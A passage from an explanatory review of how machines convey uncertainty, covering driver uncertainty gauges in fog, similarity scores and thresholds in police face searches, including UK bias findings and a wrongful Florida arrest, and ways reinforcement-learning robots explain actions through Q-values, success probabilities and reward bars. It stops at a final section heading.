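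At the end of the drive, in the thickest fog, the car sounded an alarm and asked the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. At 70 mph, seven seconds is about 220 metres, more than twice as far as anyone could see. The driver also had to allow for another vehicle passing on the right.

| Average result | With the gauge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
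| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time from alarm to first action | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

Drivers with the gauge left more room and swerved less, but the difference in time to first action was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain in time to collision is uncertain with so few drivers (p = .032), and the reported test implies a range of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds.

The gauge seems to have helped by preparing people before the alarm. When fog followed the clear period, drivers with the gauge shifted about 22% of their time from the tablet to the road, while the other group did not significantly change where they looked. Drivers with the gauge also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation (p = .037). Their stated trust in the car fell as visibility fell, whereas trust in the other group did not vary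 with visibility.

Kunze and colleagues interpret this as better calibration of trust. Trust did follow the gauge, but the experiment can't show how well the gauge followed the car's reliability, because the researchers set it directly from the fog and the car drove without fault at every level until the one failure. Nobody could check whether "110" was twice as risky as "80", because a heart rate, unlike a probability, doesn't specify how often the car will fail.

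The failure also came when the gauge was at its maximum, the most favourable case for the gauge. If the car had failed in clear weather with the gauge at 50, drivers who had learned to relax at that level might have done worse than drivers with no gauge. The car detected the danger and sounded an alarm, so the experiment did not test what happens when the car misses an object altogether.

A plainer warning, such as a spoken "thick fog, please watch the road", might have worked as well, but no group in the experiment heard one. Both groups could see the fog if they looked up, and the gauge showed them little beyond that it was getting thicker and that this mattered.

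### The attention that the gauge costs

Drivers with the gauge completed fewer search tasks than those without it, even when uncertainty was at its lowest, so watching it hindered their work on the tasks even then. They spent about 12% of their time before the alarm looking at it. They also rated the drive as more effortful (p < .001) and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes.

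This differs from Helldin and colleagues' result, where the gauge left people more time for other things. The two experiments used different displays and tasks, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. But the drawback in Kunze and colleagues' experiment is easy to understand, because a driver who wants to know when a number changes has to keep looking at it, and each look takes time away from the road and the tablet.

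Watching the gauge also takes effort on every drive, though it helps only in an emergency. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that one failure in 20 minutes is more than a real system would produce. If the car instead failed on one foggy drive in 1,000, a driver would see the gauge reach its maximum without a failure on the other 999. The researchers doubt that people would keep watching it for long, particularly if the car was performing safely, and if they stopped, the gauge could not prepare them for a failure.

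### Displays that need fewer glances

Kunze (2019) argues in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* that drivers who are busy with another task are likely to miss changes on a display that requires their full attention. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Conveying Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays in the Context of Automated Driving* with displays that people can follow without looking straight at them. Such a display should go unnoticed while nothing changes, then become more insistent as uncertainty rises, until it demands action. In *Preliminary evaluation of variables for communicating uncertainties using a Haptic seat* (2018), the same group considered a vibrating seat, which can reach a driver whose eyes are on a tablet.

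A display in the driver's peripheral vision or in the seat can carry only a simple message. It might convey "pay more attention", but it would struggle to convey that the car is sure of its lane and unsure of the vehicle in front. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, used a simulator to test showing drivers a separate uncertainty for each of several functions of the car. Less experienced drivers benefited most from this information when taking over control from the car. Interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major obstacle to the benefits.

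A different approach is to put the driver's non-driving activity on a head-up display, which projects an image into the driver's view of the road. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes three designs for this setup. They communicate the car's uncertainty to the driver and aim to draw the driver's gaze back to the road.

The design of the display also affects how quickly people can take in the information. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed videos of simulated automated driving to 280 people and footage from a real prototype to 238 people. The displays included the car's predictions of where other road users would go, and colour conveyed the uncertainty of these predictions best. Showing the car's own planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of others made people feel safer. Feeling safer is an improvement only if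 the predictions are reliable enough to justify it. The participants also only watched videos, so they did not have to act on the predictions.

### When there is time to use a percentage

A car may display how accurate its suggestions are, and the driver must combine that accuracy with the stakes of the decision. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how well drivers do this. They first asked 315 people to rate, on a 21-point scale, the gains and losses from decisions such as overtaking or avoiding a collision. Weighting these ratings by the accuracy of the car's suggestions gives the expected reward of each decision.

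Suppose the car suggests overtaking, and a driver rates a safe overtake at +3, a dangerous one at −10 and staying behind at 0. If the car is right 90% of the time, the expected value of overtaking is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = +1.7, so the driver should overtake. At 70%, it is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9, so the driver should stay behind. The two choices have equal expected value at about 77%.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues then ran two simulator experiments with 54 people each. Drivers who had more than about 3.5 seconds came close to the decisions with the highest value by their own ratings. Drivers with less time tended to make the same simple, cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested. This is often sensible, but it means a percentage shown with a late alarm will probably have little effect, however accurate it is.

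The same seems to hold for a gauge. The drivers in fog had seven seconds after the alarm but first touched the controls after little more than two, so any help the gauge gave them came mostly before the alarm. A gauge is therefore most likely to help when conditions worsen gradually and the driver needs only an occasional reminder to look up. It can help least when the detector misses a pedestrian on a clear day, because the gauge stays low and the display has no box to put a score on.

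## Similarity scores and thresholds in police face searches

Police use face searches to look for an unknown person, such as a man on a shop's security camera, among stored photographs of people whose names they know. The search scores how alike two photographs are, whereas a car's detector scores whether an object is there at all. Investigators often see the similarity score as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for the chance that they have found the right person.

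### From two photographs to a score

The stored photographs are called the gallery, and the photograph of the unknown person is called the probe. A program finds the face in the probe and uses a neural network to convert it into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates for photographs of different people.

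The program then compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery. A common measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when each is treated as an arrow in space. The formula gives 1 when the arrows point the same way and a value close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppliers convert this value to a scale of their choice, such as a percentage or a number up to 1,000.

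Finally, the program ranks the gallery by score and returns the highest-scoring faces as a list of candidates. Police can limit the number of candidates, set a threshold that candidates must pass, or both. Without a threshold, every search returns a full list, even if the wanted person is not in the gallery and every candidate is wrong.

### Why the score is not a probability

A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program that searches the UK's Police National Database, and the test photographs happened to include a pair of identical twins. The program never mistook one twin for the other, but comparisons between the twins scored in the range typical of two photographs of the same person.

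Scores from different programs are not comparable either, so when two police forces use different software, nobody can tell from their thresholds which is stricter. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that London's Metropolitan Police use a threshold of 0.64 for live cameras, while Essex Police use 55 with another supplier's software.

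A similarity score can have excellent discrimination and no calibration, but people often describe it as if it were calibrated. A UK Parliament briefing quoted by Biometric Update calls 0.6 an "accuracy threshold". The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the result a "probability score" while criticizing officers who treat matches as evidence.

### Ten innocent people above the threshold

Suppose a program has a false match rate of one in 100,000, meaning that it wrongly passes one in every 100,000 comparisons between different people. A search of a gallery of one million people makes one million comparisons, so about ten innocent people will pass the threshold. If the wanted person is also in the gallery and passes, the list has eleven candidates, and only one of them (9%) is right. If the wanted person is not in the gallery, all ten candidates are wrong.

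The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines what an investigator knew before the search with what the search adds:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if it is the right person / chance of a match if it is someone else)

If the wanted person is certainly in the gallery and everyone in it is equally likely to be that person, the odds for each person before the search are about 1 to 1,000,000. If the program always passes the right person, a match is 1 / 0.00001 = 100,000 times as likely for that person as for anyone else. That is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that the odds after the match are only 1 to 10, or one chance in eleven.

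The table keeps the false match rate the same and changes only the gallery size. It assumes that the wanted person is in the gallery and passes the threshold.

| People in the gallery | Innocent people expected to pass | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 million | 10 | 9% |
| 19 million | 190 | 0.5% |

An investigator who can see all the scores can judge a candidate more accurately than these averages allow, because a candidate who scores far above the rest is more likely to be the right person. An investigator who is told only that there was "a match" can't make that comparison. The scores also don't reflect where a candidate lives or was on the day of the crime, which can change the odds as much as the face does.

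### The dispute over Amazon's 80%

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, on the 535 members of the US Congress. It searched 25,000 arrest photographs for each member and left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

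Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for recognizing everyday objects and that it advised police to use 99%. It searched for members of Congress in a gallery of more than 850,000 faces with the threshold set to 99% and reported no false matches.

The two results are compatible. The ACLU's test involved more than 13 million comparisons, so its 28 false matches amount to about one in every 480,000 comparisons. That rate is lower than in the example above, yet 5% of the searches produced a false match. A higher threshold removes false matches but also loses some genuine ones, and neither test measured how many.

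At least one police force did not follow Amazon's advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching in 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

### Error rates in current tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public comparison of face search programs. Suppliers score similarity on different scales, so NIST sets each program's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms and then counts how often the program misses the right person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports this comparison using 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

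NIST's largest mugshot test now searches a gallery of 12 million identities. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of face search programs, announced in August that it had come first in every type of mugshot search. It also claimed to have cut errors in searches of visa and border photographs by more than 40% compared with an entry it submitted in 2025. Both claims are the company's own, and a police force cannot work out from a ranking how many errors to expect with its own photographs.

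The National Physical Laboratory published error rates for each threshold. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people who were not. Without a threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold.

| Threshold | Searches that returned a wrong candidate for a person who was not in the gallery | Searches that found a person who was |
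|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Even with these figures, what a score means depends on how many of the wanted people are in the gallery. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80. If half of the wanted people are in the gallery, about 495 searches find the right person and 14 return only a wrong one, so 97% of the searches with a result are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are in the gallery, about 50 searches find the right person and 26 return only a wrong one, so 66% are right.

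The photographs in this test were also much better than most security footage. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and the faces were in focus. The laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality and that users may have to adjust the threshold.

### The UK threshold, raised and lowered again

British police search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published results showing that one threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups.

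At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The estimate for white people has a standard error as large as the estimate itself, so the ratio between the groups is uncertain, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference (p < .001). Most wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person being searched for, so innocent Black and Asian people in the database were at greater risk of appearing on a candidate list.

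At a threshold of 0.90, the program returned no wrong candidates for any group, but it missed more people. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase. According to police inspectorate findings summarized in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

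The council's documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces saw this as a loss of useful leads, but the figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, which suggests that many of the matches police lost were false. But correct matches from blurred footage tend to score lower than those from clear photographs, so police may have lost many more of them than the test implies. Forces would have needed records of which matches led to the right person to settle the question, and the inspectorate found that they often lacked them.

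The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that at the police's setting, the program finds more than 99% of people who are in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

A gallery of 19 million is about 105 times as large as the laboratory's. If the false match rate at 0.80 stayed the same, the average search of that gallery would return about three wrong candidates. The true number is probably lower, because 44% of searches returned nobody even at the old setting, and because white men, who had the lowest false match rate, account for most arrests. Still, the 2.7% of test searches that returned a wrong candidate is not a reliable guide to how often police will see one.

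After the results came out, the Home Office said it had bought a new program with settings that show no significant difference between groups. The police reissued their training and guidance. The ICO, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Cognitec, which supplied the old program, pointed out in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and said that later versions had much less bias.

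### A "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, is suing the police over an arrest in August 2024. This account comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives his side but also quotes the police's notes and warrant.

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. O'Connell's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

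The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates the search returned or their scores. It does not name the program that produced the score. The Florida database that the sheriff's office can use had more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the program searched that database, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would put about 385 wrong images above the threshold.

O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man. O'Connell then arranged for the restaurant's manager to see six photographs, including Dillon's. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of Dillon, although she had been busy that night and had not followed the man's conversation with the girl.

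Her choice did not independently confirm the match, because the program had picked Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. Police usually choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble their suspect, so the program's candidate is likely to look the most like the culprit even if he is innocent. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches and says that more than half involved a line-up like this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number of documented cases at at least nine in March 2026. Neither count shows how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many arrests follow a match.

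Other evidence suggested that the man was not Dillon. The manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. Suppose the match alone gave odds of 1 to 10 that the man was Dillon. If only 1% of the restaurant's regulars live that far away, compared with half of the innocent people in the gallery, Dillon's address would lower the odds to 1 to 500.

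The warrant application repeated the 93% and left out Dillon's address, his denial and the plate search. A judge signed it, police arrested him at home, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charge in October 2024, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification*. The Jacksonville sheriff, whom Dillon is also suing, has rejected how O'Connell seems to have read the score. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) quotes the sheriff as saying that he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face match as grounds for an arrest.

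### What reviewers do with a score or a rank

Police forces generally rely on a person to catch the program's mistakes. This is hard because the program has already removed everyone who looks clearly different. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

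The order of the list can influence experts too. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) secretly changed the position of the matching print in computer-generated lists given to fingerprint examiners. The examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. Reviewing the results of a face search is the same kind of task.

In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some pairs came with a label giving an earlier decision of "same" or "different". The labels changed how much similarity people required before they called a pair a match, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. A "same" label made people accept more pairs, both matching and non-matching, much as people in the deception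 study accepted more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The effect was about the same whether the label came from a computer or a person.

These experiments suggest that reviewers should compare the faces before they see a score or a rank. The UK rules require a trained operator and then an investigating officer to review each match, but both know the program has selected the candidate. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for a burglary 100 miles from his home. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. The force said its officers had relied on their own visual assessment after the match.

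The inspectorate could not establish whether the program's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but it found that investigators sometimes acted on a match without corroborating it. A match does not count as legal evidence of identification, and roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

### The two-person rule in the EU

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Developers must design them so that nobody acts on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027.

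A second check helps most when it is independent of the first. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of lookalikes and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm 9%. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. The article requires separate verification but does not prohibit showing both reviewers the same score, which could lead them to make the same mistake.

Police may not have to follow the rule, because the article allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 26(10) prohibits legally harmful decisions about a person based solely on the output of a face search carried out after the event. But in Dillon's case the police also had a witness who was certain, so such a provision would protect someone like him only if a court recognized that her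 choice depended on the same match.

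## Robots that explain an action by its expected reward or chance of success

A robot that learns by trial and error often picks the action with the highest Q-value, the total future reward it expects from that action. Like a similarity score, a Q-value is easy to mistake for a probability. When a user asks why the robot turned right, its most direct answer is the Q-value for turning right. To make that answer easier to understand, researchers have either converted the Q-value into a chance of success or split it into the separate gains and losses the robot expects.

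### How a robot arrives at a Q-value

In reinforcement learning, a robot takes an action, observes the new situation and receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to find a table in a building with six rooms. Two equally long routes led from the first room to the table, each through two other rooms. Those four rooms also had exits from the building, and the robot could not return once it left. The robot earned 1 for reaching the table, lost 1 for leaving the building and got nothing for any other move.

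The robot stores a Q-value for every action in every room and corrects it after each move:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, s is the room, a is the action, r is the reward the robot has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next room and the next action. The learning rate α (0.3) sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ (0.9) makes a reward worth 10% less for every extra move it takes to reach.

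Suppose an action has a Q-value of 0.5 and earns no reward, and the next action has a Q-value of 0.8. The robot calculates a new estimate for the first action, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and moves the old Q-value 30% of the way towards it, to 0.566. Over hundreds of attempts, these updates carry the reward for reaching the table back to earlier moves. On a three-move route, the last move ends up with a Q-value of 1, the one before it with at most 0.9, and the first with at most 0.81.

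### Why a user cannot read the number

After training, the robot could explain its first move by saying, "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621". This number combines the chance of reaching the table, the chance of leaving the building and the number of moves still to come. A user cannot separate these and might mistake the number for a 62% chance of success. The Q-value is about 0.62 for a robot that is certain to reach the table after four or five further moves, and also for a robot whose next move has an 81% chance of reaching the table and a 19% chance of leaving the building (0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62).

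The designer also chooses the scale of the rewards, so the same prospects could equally have a Q-value of 62.1.

### Three ways to obtain a chance of success

Cruz and colleagues proposed three methods for giving users a probability instead. The simplest relies on memory. The robot records every action it takes and whether the attempt ended at the table, and then calculates:

P = (times it took the action in successful attempts) / (times it took the action in all attempts)

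After 50 attempts, this method gave 70% for going right from the first room, 64% for staying there and 48% for going left. These are real frequencies over the robot's whole training, including the early attempts before it had learned anything about the building. If a robot reaches the table in 20 of its first 100 attempts and 98 of the next 100, the method gives 59%, although the robot now succeeds nearly every time. The record also keeps growing, and the method is impractical for a robot that works from camera images, because its camera will hardly ever produce exactly the same image twice.

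Another method has the robot learn the probability alongside the Q-value, in a second table:

new P(s, a) = P(s, a) + α × [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The success flag φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The calculation has no discount, so a distant table does not lower the figure. Recent attempts count for more than early ones, so the figure is closer to a forecast of what the robot will do now. The method requires a second lookup table or, for a robot that works from images, a second neural network to train.

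The remaining method needs no extra memory because it calculates the figure from the Q-value. If a robot is going to receive a reward R after n further moves, its Q-value is roughly R × γⁿ. The number of moves is therefore about log(Q/R) / log γ. Cruz and colleagues rescaled this distance to get a number that is 1 at the goal and falls as the goal gets further away:

P ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. For Q = 0.621 and R = 1, the logarithm is −0.207. Half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897. The robot can now say that moving right gave it an 89.7% probability of reaching the table.

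### Whether 89.7% is a real frequency

The formula assumes that the robot will get the reward and estimates only how far away the reward is. Cruz and colleagues chose the formula's constants to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods. The output therefore measures distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and robots with a figure of 89.7% will not necessarily succeed 89.7% of the time.

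Each row of the table applies the formula to a robot that receives a single reward at the end and whose true chance of success is 100%.

| Further moves needed after this one | Q-value (γ = 0.9, R = 1) | "Chance of success" (γ = 0.9) | "Chance of success" (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 89% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 77% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 54% | 96% |
| 44 | 0.01 | 0% | 90% |

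With a discount factor of 0.9, the displayed chance of success drops by 2.3 percentage points for each additional move remaining, so a robot that never fails shows 0% when it is 44 moves from the end. The figure also depends on the discount factor, a training setting that users never see.

The formula can also overestimate the chance of success. Suppose a single move decides the outcome, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Q-value then equals the true chance of success, but the formula turns a 50% chance into 85% and a 10% chance into 50%.

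During training in the six-room building, the formula's figures typically differed from the memory method's by 8 to 10 percentage points. Cruz and colleagues considered this close enough for the formula to replace the memory method. But the memory method does not measure the trained robot's success rate either. The building was also small, so distance alone could lower the formula's figure by less than five points on the shortest route.

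*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021) describes a harder test, a game in which agents had to destroy a swarm of aliens. All nine trained agents could do this, but the formula gave them about a 68% chance of success at the start of the game.

Negative Q-values cause a further problem because they have no logarithm. In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) got negative Q-values when they trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox. They rescaled the Q-values for each location so that the lowest was just above 0 and the highest was close to R. As they acknowledge, an agent that has failed to learn its task can still show a high chance of success after this rescaling. For example, if a drone's Q-values at one location have ranged from −90 to −80,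 the action at −80 is given an almost 100% chance of success.

The formula keeps actions in the same order as their Q-values, apart from ties at 0% and 100%, so users can see which of two actions the robot rated higher. But judging whether the robot is likely enough to succeed to be left alone requires the percentage itself to be accurate as well as the order.

### What people thought of the two explanations

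How people react to the explanations is a separate question from whether the explanations are accurate. For *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who finished in under five minutes, which left 183.

Participants saw four scenarios: a robot crossing an island, the robot in the six-room building, an arm sorting coloured objects, and a small humanoid robot in a real version of the building. For each of eight moves, they saw the situation before and after the move, a question to the robot about it, and the robot's answer. The answer used either Q-values or chances of success, chosen at random. Participants rated the answer's usefulness from 0 to 10.

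| Participants' own rating of their machine-learning expertise | Answers with Q-values | Answers with chances of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 0 to 2 out of 10 (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High, 8 to 10 out of 10 (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Some of the Q-value answers must have sounded absurd to people without training. On the island, the robot said that it had moved east because the move had a Q-value of −0.411. A negative number looks like a reason not to make the move, and a user couldn't tell whether the other moves were worse. The alternative wording gave the move a 65.6% probability of reaching the goal.

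People with little expertise also gave higher ratings to answers that compared two actions than to answers about one action (7.88 against 7.25 when the answers used chances of success). But the two kinds of answer were about different moves, so the difference may have come from the moves.

The 5.6-point gap among people with little expertise is too large to dismiss as chance, although the study did not test it directly. Its tests compared the ratings with 5, the midpoint of the scale, and showed that people rated Q-values below it and chances of success above it. No test supports the one-point gap among the 22 experts.

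Participants also made no decisions, such as whether to let a robot continue, and Cruz and colleagues say they did not evaluate trust. Participants had no way to check the percentages either. One answer gave a 95.8% chance for a Q-value of 0.744, for which the formula gives 93.6%. The ratings therefore show that people prefer a percentage, but not that it would help them. A wrong percentage may even do more harm than a Q-value people can't understand, because they are more likely to act on it.

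### Splitting the expected reward into its parts

A chance of success leaves out what the robot stands to gain or lose. Reward decomposition keeps the expected reward and shows what it consists of. The designer sorts the rewards into kinds, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but a display can now show one bar for each kind of reward. Suppose that a program in a war game can attack an enemy fort or an enemy tank:

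| Kind of reward | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemies | +40 | +30 |
| Destruction of enemies | +70 | +60 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −50 | −10 |
| Damage to towns | −20 | −5 |
| Total Q-value | +40 | +75 |

The totals show only that the program rates attacking the tank higher. The bars show that it predicts more harm to the enemy from attacking the fort (110 points against 90) but also far greater losses on its own side (70 against 15). A player who knows that no friendly fort is in danger can see that the −50 is wrong and that the program should probably attack the fort.

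The bars don't separate the size of a loss from its probability. A bar of −50 could mean a certain loss of 50 points or a one-in-ten chance of losing 500, and a user might treat these differently.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. The researchers built a simple war game in which a program had to attack one quarter of a map each turn. The program learned from six kinds of reward, such as those for damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one.

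At each of 14 turns, participants predicted which object the program would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw the reward bars, one saw saliency maps, and one saw both the bars and the maps. Saliency maps highlight the features of the game that most affected the program's estimates. At the end, participants described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

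People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps scored higher than those who saw neither (F(1,59) = 8.37, p = .005). Neither explanation alone improved scores significantly compared with no explanation. But when Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who didn't (F(1,122) = 6.45, p = .012). That F value implies the bars accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086).

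The bars also exposed an error in the program. They showed large expected losses from damage to friendly forts and towns, even for many attacks on enemies. The program had learned with the same update rule as the robot in the six-room building, which updates its estimates using the next action the agent actually takes, including random moves made to explore. Some of those random moves hit friendly targets during training, and the expected losses remained in the estimates after the random moves stopped. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia". All eight had seen the bars, though they were a small share of the participants who had.

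Better understanding did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely from turn to turn, and no group improved with practice. In three of the 14 turns, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. Some participants found the amount of information confusing, and 17 of the 27 times that someone ran out of time were in the group with both explanations. Participants made each prediction before they saw the bars for that turn, so the experiment tested what they had learned from earlier turns rather than whether bars help someone judge the decision they describe.

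### Later tests of reward explanations

In later experiments, people had the narrower task of working out what an agent valued. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reward bars made people better at this in a Pac-Man game and a driving simulation. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour in selected situations did not improve on the bars alone.

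Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, obtained a different result with another kind of video. Their agents drove on a simulated motorway and differed in how much they valued speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane. The videos showed what happened after the agent's chosen action and what would have happened after its second choice. In an experiment with 115 people, participants judged the agents' preferences correctly 45% of the time with reward bars, 42% with the videos, 64% with both and 31% with only a summary of the agent's driving.

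The bars and videos may work well together because a bar's size depends on what the agent can do as well as what it prefers. An agent that strongly prefers the right-hand lane may still have a small bar for it when other cars block the way, and the video shows those cars.

Participants did not seem to notice how much the combination helped. Their confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the explanations. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three versions. They again did best with the combination, but 26 of them ranked it last.

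Ratings were an equally poor guide in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

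| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Users' rating of their understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Forecasts of expected reward came second in how accurately people identified goals but last in people's ratings. Much of their success came from the goal of losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. Accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals. People who said they were confident or very confident in an answer based on these forecasts were right only 37% of the time.

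People gave the description of the next action almost the same rating as the video, although they did only slightly better than guessing with it. This weakens the case for judging explanations by how useful people say they are, as the 2022 survey by Cruz and colleagues did.

### Success rates from real tests

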